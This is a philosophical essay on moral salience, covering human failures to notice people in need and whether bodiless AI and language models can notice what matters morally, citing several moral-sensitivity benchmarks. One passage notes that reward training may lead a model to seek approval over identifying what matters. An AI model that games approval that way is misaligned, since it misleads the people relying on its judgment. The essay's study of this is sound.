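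Toribio agrees with Vance and Werner that attention is central, but she thinks they leave open what directs it. Her answer uses the philosopher Jessie Munton's idea of a "salience structure", which is how easily different pieces of information come to mind. The light is salient to the witness because she has learned what red lights mean, and that knowledge comes to her easily. For a sensitive person, the information that comes most easily is organised around right and wrong. This account fits the evidence better than the idea of a special moral form of sight. It also means that two people with equally good eyesight and the same principles, such as John and Joan, may differ only in what comes readily to mind.

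### Answering for what one fails to notice

Many people would think a little less of John, although he did not decide to ignore the woman. In *Salience and what matters*, Archer tries to explain how such criticism can be fair. In one of her examples, someone on a blind date is so taken with the other person's looks that he doesn't notice how rude she is to the waiter. A friend might reasonably tell him not to be so shallow. Yet people can't decide what will stand out to them the way they can decide to raise an arm.

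People have some indirect control over what they notice, because they can train their habits of attention, as Murdoch recommended. But Archer thinks the friend's remark is about the evening itself, not about years of poor training. She compares salience with belief. A person cannot decide to believe that it is raining, but her belief expresses her own assessment of the evidence, so others can ask her to defend it. Similarly, Archer holds that his finding the woman's looks so salient is the same thing as his assessing them as what matters in that situation. This assessment comes from his broader outlook, so a single out-of-character lapse counts for less.

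Archer discusses two kinds of case that do not fit her account easily. A fire alarm dominates everyone's attention even when they know it is only a test. A parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be unable to stop thinking about her unwashed hands while her child describes his day at school, though she knows that the child matters more. Archer says one could limit the account to ordinary cases or deny that these are cases of salience in the full sense. Limiting it seems sensible, but then it matters how many failures to notice are ordinary in Archer's sense and how many have another cause, such as hurry or a demanding task.

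### Seminarians and runners

Having a living body with needs of its own isn't enough for noticing what matters morally, since people have such bodies and still often fail to notice a person in trouble. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson tested students training for the ministry at Princeton. Each student had to walk to another building and give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for graduates. Before each student left, the experimenter told him either that he had a few minutes to spare, that the assistant was ready for him, or that he was already late. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

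In 2011, Christopher Chabris and colleagues measured noticing more directly, in an experiment prompted by the case of Kenneth Conley, a Boston police officer. While chasing a suspect, Conley had run past other officers beating a man. He said he had not seen the beating, and a jury convicted him of perjury, though the courts later overturned the verdict. Participants in the experiment ran behind a man and counted how often he touched his head. Their route took them past two men pretending to beat up a third.

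| Experiment | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seminarians | Time to spare | 63% offered help |
| Seminarians | On time | 45% offered help |
| Seminarians | Late | 10% offered help |
| Runners | At night | 35% noticed the fight |
| Runners | By day | 56% noticed the fight |
| Runners | By day, counting touches by each hand separately | 42% noticed the fight |
| Runners | By day, not counting | 72% noticed the fight |

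Some of the seminarians on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Preparing that talk did not reliably make students more helpful. Of those assigned the parable, 53% offered help, compared with 29% of those assigned a talk on jobs, but with only 40 students in the experiment, this difference could have been chance. Anthony Greenwald objected that the difference was also too large to support the conclusion that the parable had no effect.

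Darley and Batson reported that some of the students who did not help only realised afterwards that the man might have needed them, whereas others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided to go on because the experimenter was relying on them. So hurry may have kept some students from noticing that the man might need help, and led others to go on even though they had noticed. McDowell would say that even the anxious students did not see the situation as a virtuous person would have, but their anxiety suggests that they saw it fairly well.

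The runners' failures were clearer, because the researchers asked them what they had seen. The difference between night and day is based on only 20 people at night and 16 by day, and may not be real. The effect of counting is better supported, and it is a problem for Archer's account. A runner who missed the fight presumably did not think that touches to the head mattered more than a beating. Counting them, as he had been asked to do, used up the attention he would have needed to notice the fight. His failure to notice is weak evidence about his outlook, and John's might be too if he was trying to remember which stop he wanted.

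### Whom people help

Other experiments examine who gets help. In 2005, Mark Levine and colleagues had Manchester United supporters write about their team and then walk past a runner who fell and seemed to hurt his ankle. Twelve out of 13 helped when he wore a Manchester United shirt, compared with 3 out of 10 when he wore a Liverpool shirt. In a second experiment, the supporters wrote about being football fans in general. Eight out of 10 helped the man when he wore a United shirt and 7 out of 10 when he wore a Liverpool shirt, but only 2 out of 9 helped when he wore a plain shirt. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people are more likely to help someone they see as similar to themselves, and that a few minutes of writing can change whom they see that way.

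If one victim with a name and a face moves people more than any number of anonymous ones, the effect is much weaker than charities and popular books suggest. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of the five dollars they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment online with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no difference. A 2016 review of earlier studies had already found an average effect close to zero, with a correlation of 0.05.

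In 2013, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann found that physical distance by itself made no difference to how strongly people thought somebody was obliged to help. Distance seemed to matter in everyday cases because people nearby are also easier to help and more likely to belong to the same group.

The studies of single victims and distance are limited because the researchers told participants about the person in need. Outside the laboratory, distance often determines whether anyone finds out at all. Joan could notice the woman's discomfort because they were in the same carriage. She may also have noticed it because she has carried heavy shopping herself and knows how the handles cut into the fingers. Her body helped her in both ways, but it also kept her from seeing passengers in the other carriages, and if she had been late and running for the doors, she might have missed the woman too.

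Upbringing can help people notice what matters morally, but it can also lead them to miss it. Herman (1997), in *Moral Literacy*, says that parents pass on their faults to their children and that some of the values children absorb come from unjust institutions. Munton's account of prejudice, which Toribio relies on, describes one way this can happen. A prejudiced person need not believe anything false. It may be enough that when she meets a man from a certain group, information about crime comes to mind more readily than other things she knows, such as that he looks ill. She may sincerely believe in equality and still not notice that she is treating him badly.

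Herman compares moral competence to literacy. Both are skills people have to learn from others, in a particular language or culture, and both let them go beyond what they were taught. A child who has learned to read can read books her teachers would have disliked. Similarly, someone raised to give up her seat only to the elderly can learn to notice other people who need it. But she first has to realize that she has been overlooking them, which may not happen until one of them asks her for the seat.

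## Can an artificial agent notice what matters morally without a body?

Suppose a robot with cameras is standing in the underground carriage with John and Joan. It can detect a woman, two full shopping bags and a lack of free seats. To do what Joan did, it would also have to recognize that the woman's discomfort bears on what somebody ought to do. John failed to do this even though he had a human body, so a body is not enough, but it might still be necessary.

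A moral agent can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Noticing what matters morally is only part of this. A three-year-old may notice that another child is crying and bring him a blanket, but nobody would seriously blame her if she ignored him. Philosophers writing about machines have mostly asked what moral agency requires, so their arguments apply to noticing only where agency depends on it.

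### A skill without a rulebook

One argument that machines cannot notice what matters morally starts from the idea that nobody can write down how to do it. Graff's *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) defines moral sensitivity as an "uncodified, practical skill" of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant, and how. Florka's *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* reports some agreement that an artificial moral agent would need this skill, and cites Graff for the view that engineers have not managed to build it.

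Engineers have tried writing moral rules for machines, but the rules turn out to be too rigid. A robot that offers help only to people who are elderly, pregnant or on crutches will ignore a healthy woman with heavy bags. Engineers have also tried training machines on examples of moral behaviour, but according to Graff, the machines have not generalised from them as people do.

These failures alone show only that nobody has succeeded yet. McDowell's discussion of rules suggests why success might be out of reach. If people agree about new cases only because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, a machine would have to share that sense too. People plausibly get it from a human form of life, in which everyone starts out helpless, gets tired, depends on others and eventually dies. A robot could learn from a thousand examples of tired passengers and still judge the next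 one in a way no person would, like the pupil who wrote 1,004 after 1,000.

Machines might still do well in restricted public domains. A program that allocates hospital appointments may succeed because a public body has already listed what counts, such as urgency and waiting time, and wants the same list applied to everybody. No such list exists for comforting a friend. But even the hospital will sometimes have a patient whose case is special for an unlisted reason, perhaps because he cares for a disabled son he cannot leave alone. To handle that case well, the program would need to notice that an unlisted fact matters, and it lacks that skill.

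The argument is weakest where it moves from needing a form of life to needing a body. People's writing is also a product of their form of life, and a model trained on enough of it might pick up their sense of how to apply moral concepts to new cases. Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

### Parthemore and Whitby's conditions

Parthemore and Whitby (2014), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts*, ask when it is appropriate to hold something responsible for its actions. They say that a moral agent must:

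- belong to a culture, and specifically to a moral one;
- have a suitable physical body;
- be alive, in some substantive sense;
- be aware of itself;
- have sophisticated concepts, including a concept of morality;
- be able to communicate its moral agency through signs.

The 2012 conference version of the paper describes these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It says that anyone who proposes a moral agent that fails one of them must explain why that agent should still count as one, but it does not claim that the conditions are true by definition.

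Parthemore and Whitby argue that a moral agent needs a body because it has to carry out the actions for which others hold it accountable, and give them evidence for doing so. This does not obviously require arms and legs. A software agent that cancels a disabled passenger's ticket has done something that matters, and its records may show why it did so. Parthemore and Whitby also warn that a simulated moral agent is only a model of one. That is fair for an agent that acts only inside a simulation, but this one has cancelled a real ticket.

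The requirement of life matters much more to the argument. It comes from the cognitive scientist Jordan Zlatev, who argued that only living systems are capable of meaning because only they have intrinsic value. "Alive" here means self-producing, in Maturana and Varela's sense, so an artefact with no DNA and no evolutionary history would count if it produced itself. This is essentially the enactivist argument about the bacterium and its sugar. If that argument succeeds, an agent needs a body because living things have bodies, so a separate condition about bodies adds little. If it fails, the requirement of life has little support.

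Self-awareness matters for responsibility but seems less important for noticing. It would be odd to blame an agent that did not know that it, rather than the person next to it, had done the deed. But Joan need not think about herself at all to see that the woman is uncomfortable, and Murdoch thought that the self mostly gets in the way of seeing such things.

The requirement that an agent have moral concepts bears more directly on noticing. Parthemore and Whitby expect a moral agent to connect "it is wrong for him to do this to me" with "it is wrong for me to do this to him". A passenger who resented standing with heavy bags last week, but sees nothing wrong with leaving someone else to stand today, has failed to make this connection. Parthemore and Whitby also look for flexible behaviour in new situations, and for surprise or frustration when others violate the agent's moral expectations.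 The final condition, communication through signs, excludes few current systems, since language models produce sentences about right and wrong on request.

### Moral zombies

For the philosopher Carissa Véliz, what machines lack is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person, and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity and protect the vulnerable but feel no empathy or guilt. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them:

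1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to value something.
3. A being that cannot feel cannot value anything.
4. Zombies and algorithms cannot feel, so they are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that detects someone struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. She says the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help. The robot has no desire to relieve her arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz thinks an agent must have felt some pain to understand what it means to inflict it, though not every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

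Véliz also quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who wrote that without the ability to care, a person's options would be flat and "without salience". This would mean an unfeeling robot could not pick out the woman's discomfort. If salience means that some features influence a system more than others, Shoemaker's claim is false, because a chess program weighs a threatened queen more heavily than a threatened pawn without feeling anything. If it means that some features matter *to* the system, the claim may be true, but a robot could still pick out everything Joan noticed and act on it.

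Véliz doubts that a machine could reliably behave well, even if doing so did not require feeling. She expects it to follow proxies for what matters. For example, a program that avoided making people cry, as a proxy for avoiding suffering, would refuse to vaccinate children. A programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but more exceptions would always be needed.

This objection works well against hand-written rules but less well against language models, which have learned from a lot of writing about children and injections. However, training can introduce its own stand-ins for what matters morally. When engineers reward answers that people approve of, the model may learn to win approval instead of identifying what matters, and the two will differ whenever the people giving the rewards have overlooked something.

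Véliz's claim that no one can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it differently, has held up less well. Users now often get a chatbot to change its answer by pointing out a fact it left out. Véliz could reply that the new fact is just another input, and that the chatbot hasn't been persuaded because nothing matters to it. Her argument therefore depends heavily on her third premise.

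Her argument involves the body only indirectly. She suggests that perhaps only beings with biological bodies can feel, since a racing heart and sweating skin are part of what makes people feel as they do, but she does not argue for this at length. Someone could therefore accept that morality requires feeling without accepting that feeling requires a biological body.

Véliz also worries that people who build harmful systems will escape blame if the public blames the systems instead. This is a good reason to be careful about calling machines responsible, but it is not evidence about whether they can notice what matters morally.

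### Does noticing take empathy?

Joan's experience of carrying heavy shopping may have helped her notice. Florka develops this kind of idea into an argument about machines. If people acquire moral sensitivity through empathy, and empathy means sharing another being's bodily experience, then an artificial moral agent may need a body that can share it. Florka considers which aspects of a body might matter, including metabolism, hormones and interoception (the sense of the body's internal state), and asks whether engineers could imitate them.

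Whether moral agency requires empathy is uncertain even for people. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, feeling it with them. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) discusses the philosopher Elisa Aaltola's argument that moral agency depends on affective empathy, because psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Semler objects that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, perhaps because they lack motivation. Even if they are not moral agents, the cause may be something other than their lack of affective empathy.

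The psychopath is an awkward example for Florka's argument on the narrower question of noticing. A psychopathic swindler may be better than most people at spotting who is lonely, without feeling lonely himself, but he may not see that someone's loneliness is a reason not to swindle them. Affective empathy might help him see this, but so might a sincere concern for other people that involves no shared sensation.

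Shared experience can also narrow what people notice. The Manchester United supporters were much more likely to help an injured man wearing their team's shirt, and a person who has never had chronic pain may not recognise it in a colleague who hides it well. A machine without a body would have no team or pain of its own to generalise from, but it would have learned from the writing of people who have both.

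### A robot without consciousness

Semler imagines computer scientists asking a group of philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The scientists can give the robot any ability except consciousness, so it will never experience anything. She argues that the project could succeed in principle, because four abilities that moral agency requires do not depend on consciousness.

The first is action. An agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions to act for a reason, and Semler thinks none of these has to come with a feeling. A woman who believes Switzerland is a country will take her passport to Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything.

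Moral concepts are a harder case, since pain is important to morality and people know it from their own experience. Semler answers that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use to think about other people's pain. An agent without feelings could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. Raffaele Rodogno had argued that someone who feels no moral emotions cannot fully grasp wrongness, just as a blind person cannot fully grasp red. Semler replies that a blind person can learn which moods people associate with colours and can infer why.

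Kim's experiments support Semler's reply to some extent, because people born blind reasoned about the colours of unfamiliar objects much as sighted people did. But the blind participants could reason from other kinds of experience, while Semler's robot would have none and would have to infer every kind from descriptions, which is harder.

Her third ability, responsiveness to moral reasons, includes noticing what matters morally. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander, or a slower one that would injure nobody. He needs to pick out the injury as morally relevant and count it against the quick route. His choice also has to depend on such considerations, so that he would choose differently if the facts were different. Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness, because it matters only whether an agent gets the information, not how. People often learn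 of someone's pain by being told about it, and an unfeeling agent could also detect pain from its known signs in the nervous system.

The fourth ability is moral understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, explain this in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. Semler sees nothing in these reasoning abilities that requires feeling.

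Véliz holds that an agent responds to a reason only if it feels moved by that reason. Semler points out that people often act well when they feel unmoved, or when their feelings favor the wrong act. If someone turned out to have made a long series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, nobody would conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. This argument seems right about particular decisions, but it is less decisive about a being that has never felt anything, because the person in Semler's example may have learned what matters from earlier feelings.

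Other philosophers argued that machines cannot make moral judgments because morality cannot be reduced to rules. Semler replies that this is a difficulty with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. But her description of noticing partly runs into the same difficulty, because she suggests that an agent might apply definitions of morally relevant features to its situation. No set of definitions would have included yellow shoelaces, so her robot would also have to learn from cases, which is consistent with her argument.

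Semler also concedes that people without feelings might struggle to identify morally charged situations and act on them in time. Joan had perhaps two minutes before the next station, so even if an agent could notice what matters morally without consciousness, it might do so too slowly to help anyone.

### Does her argument remove the need for a body?

Semler asks about consciousness rather than bodies. Her imaginary agent is a robot, and she supports her view by appealing to a philosophical zombie, which feels nothing but uses moral concepts exactly as people do because it is functionally identical to them. But a zombie has a complete human body that flinches, tires and sweats, so it is no evidence that something without a body would use moral concepts in the same way.

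How much Semler's argument achieves depends on why a body matters. If it matters because it makes feeling possible, as Véliz suggests, then Semler's argument, if it succeeds, removes the need for one. But a body might also matter because it puts the agent where it can find things out, and here Semler's point that information can come by different routes is relevant too. A system on a distant server could learn that the woman was struggling from a camera in the carriage or a message from Joan. Somebody has to install the camera or send the message, but neither needs to be part of the system's body.

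Semler's argument does not address the enactivist view that a body matters because it gives an agent a stake. On that view, a bacterium has a stake in finding sugar even if it feels nothing, so an agent that can do without feelings may still need a stake. Semler could add that moral reasons usually come from other beings' stakes. The woman's aching arms are a reason for Joan to stand up whether or not Joan has anything at risk. This is a strong reply, because a person who helped only when she had something to lose would not be a model of kindness. Enactivists would have to say that an agent with no stake of its own cannot recognise that anyone else has one. That may be true, but the bacterium example does not show it.

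### Learning what matters from text

A language model might learn what tends to matter morally from what people have written. Novelists describe tired strangers, and people write to advice columns to complain about passengers who would not give up their seats. On Durt's account of language models, such texts carry traces of what mattered to their writers. A model could therefore learn to pick out heavy bags and a long journey as morally relevant without having carried anything itself.

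Text also gives a distorted picture of the world. If people seldom write that bananas are yellow, they probably write even less about someone who puts up with discomfort and says nothing. Newspapers report crimes and rarely report that nothing happened, so a model may learn to link a group with crime, much as Munton describes people doing. Writers also label conduct with words such as "cruel" and "unfair", and a model might learn to respond to those words instead of the conduct.

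*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) provides some evidence of this last problem. It finds that large models often overreact to particular verbal cues but change their judgments little in cases where people change theirs considerably. It describes the models' sensitivity as "shallow" and driven by which words stand out.

Liga (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched 14 models for internal components that change their answers to moral prompts. One prompt is "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which the model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". Using sparse autoencoders, Liga found features that affected the answer, but these features responded mostly to the word "morally", not to the theft or the child.

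The results for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry out its attention comparisons, are more favourable. Liga found heads that the models used for every kind of normative judgment he tested, even when nothing in the prompt asked for a judgment. On 400 short scenarios, removing these heads reduced the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1 to 3%. The models therefore do more than react to the word "morally".

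Liga's heads handled moral and other norms alike, so they are not a special mechanism for morality. Semler thinks that having moral concepts plausibly involves telling moral norms from mere conventions, as people do when they distinguish cruelty from bad table manners. Liga's result does not show that a model cannot do this, since other components may make the distinction.

### Finding the relevant features unaided

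Most tests of moral judgment in models describe cases in which the writer has already picked out the morally important details. The appendix to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains how. Writers keep only details whose moral importance is obvious and leave out distractions such as the weather. They use words like "steal" and "lie", which show what is at stake, and often end with a choice between two options. Readers also assume that anything a short story mentions is there for a reason. If John had read in a test that "a tired woman with heavy bags has nowhere to sit", he would not have had to notice most of what Joan noticed for herself.

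Kilov and colleagues compared six models on two sets of 12 cases. The first set came from published research. For the second, they took unpublished stories about everyday life and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and hide the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. For each set, the models and 22 members of the public had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment and identify any missing information.

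Nearly 600 people per experiment then compared pairs of answers and said which was better at each task. The researchers turned these choices into a score β for each system, with the public's answers set at zero. The chance that people would prefer a system's answer to the public's is

1 / (1 + e^−β).

A score of 0.33, for example, means a chance of about 58%. The table gives these chances for the first task, identifying what matters. "No clear difference" means the score did not differ significantly from zero.

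| System | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Professional philosophers | Not tested | No clear difference |

Four models did better than the public on tidy cases, but none did on messy ones. When the relevant features were listed for them, the models were about as good as people at explaining why those features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. We would expect this if published tests overstate models' abilities by supplying the relevant features.

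The differences are smaller than the paper's phrase "striking reversal" suggests. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest at the task, would have won about four comparisons in ten. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer, so the models were competing with better-than-average human answers. GPT-4o, one of the systems tested, also prepared the new cases. Since the philosophers did no better than the public, either moral training does not help people notice what matters or the judges could not see that it had helped.

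In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave models moral questions, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Before each question they placed a short story or picture with no bearing on the case, like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Unpleasant stories generally made models less likely to choose the action that followed ordinary moral rules. In Llama 3.2, a small model, they lowered that probability by over 30% on average, even when the right choice was clear. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was often not significantly affected.

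Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Llama 3.2 cannot smell, so any effect the foul smell had on it came through words. The study shows that a system without a body can still be swayed by bodily distractions that people have described.

### Models from 2026

Newer models seem more stable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot et al., 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases about personal life, work, institutions and outsiders. Each model listed the morally relevant features of the plain case, then did so again after the researchers added an irrelevant story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history.

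A second model converted the listed features into vectors, and the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the lists. A model's lists for the plain and noisy versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, while its lists for two unrelated cases typically had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but it did not seem to change their general content. The lists from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model included as a check, were sometimes no more similar than its lists for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

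This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of noticing than the 2025 experiments because nobody compared the new models with people. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that moral sensitivity requires more than stability, since a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score.

A single serious omission can also have little effect on the measure. Suppose a model lists ten features of a plain case, and its noisy list matches nine of them with a similarity of 0.85 and the tenth with only 0.60. The average is still 0.825, even if the tenth was the only feature that should have decided the case.

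In both studies, the researchers also tell the model that there is something moral to find. Nobody in the carriage asked Joan to list the morally relevant features of her surroundings. A test closer to her situation would be to give an agent an ordinary job, such as arranging deliveries, and see whether it notices that one customer's messages suggest she is in danger. Kilov and colleagues say that their results concern reasoning about written cases and do not show how a model would behave in practice.

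### Can any benchmark measure how ethical a system is?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark could measure how ethical an AI system is. They say that researchers who score answers as morally correct have to assume that there are objective moral facts, which they are not usually entitled to do.

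LaCroix and Luccioni are particularly critical of tests based on moral dilemmas. In one example, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, someone can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. A utilitarian would act in both cases, whereas a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push the man. Philosophers invented such cases to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so treating one option as the right answer misuses them. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather researchers talked about values, because researchers would then have to say whose values they are testing for.

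This is a convincing argument against a single score for being ethical, but a weaker one against tests of noticing, because people who disagree about whether to push the man usually agree that his death matters. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both fault a model that left him out. The studies by Kilov and colleagues do not mark verdicts as right or wrong, but the problem partly remains in the 2025 experiments, which relied on what their judges, mostly from Britain and North America, thought worth noticing. The 2026 study avoids judges by measuring only stability.

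A test can show that a model missed something morally important, even if it cannot certify that the model will notice everything important. A driving examiner can likewise fail someone who did not see a cyclist without having a complete theory of good driving. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, but that researchers can still study how well the models' outputs handle morally relevant information.

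### What the prompt has already picked out

When a person uses a model as a tool, the person has done most of the noticing before the model receives any text. John would have had to notice the woman before he could type, "There is a woman standing here with heavy bags. Should I offer her my seat?" Almost any chatbot would then have told him to offer it.

The user's choice of words matters as well as her choice of facts. If she writes that her neighbour "stole" her parking space, she has done what writers of moral vignettes do, and has probably cast herself as the victim. If she asks whether he behaved "morally", she has also supplied the word that Liga's features respond to most.

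Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to write a message moving an employee to the late shift. She mentions that the team is short of staff but not that the employee collects his daughter from school, perhaps because she has forgotten. However morally sensitive the chatbot is, it cannot find that fact in her prompt. If she had spoken to the employee in person, she might have seen dismay on his face. Having a body can therefore help someone notice what matters morally by allowing them to be present, though in this example that person is the manager rather than the chatbot.

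The chatbot could ask whether the change would cause him any difficulty. In the 2025 experiments, people judged four of the six models better than the public at identifying missing information in the published cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept its advantage in the harder cases, even though it was worse than the public at finding the relevant features that were present. A model might therefore help by reminding people what they have left out. The manager still has to want the question, and the model is less likely to ask it if a developer has trained it to answer quickly and without fuss.

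A model watching through a camera in John's glasses could tell him, without being prompted, that the woman looked uncomfortable, and then he would have no excuse. But it could not report everything in the carriage, so somebody would have to decide what was worth interrupting him for. The developer could set this in advance for all users or let each user choose. John would be badly placed to choose, because he does not know what he fails to notice.
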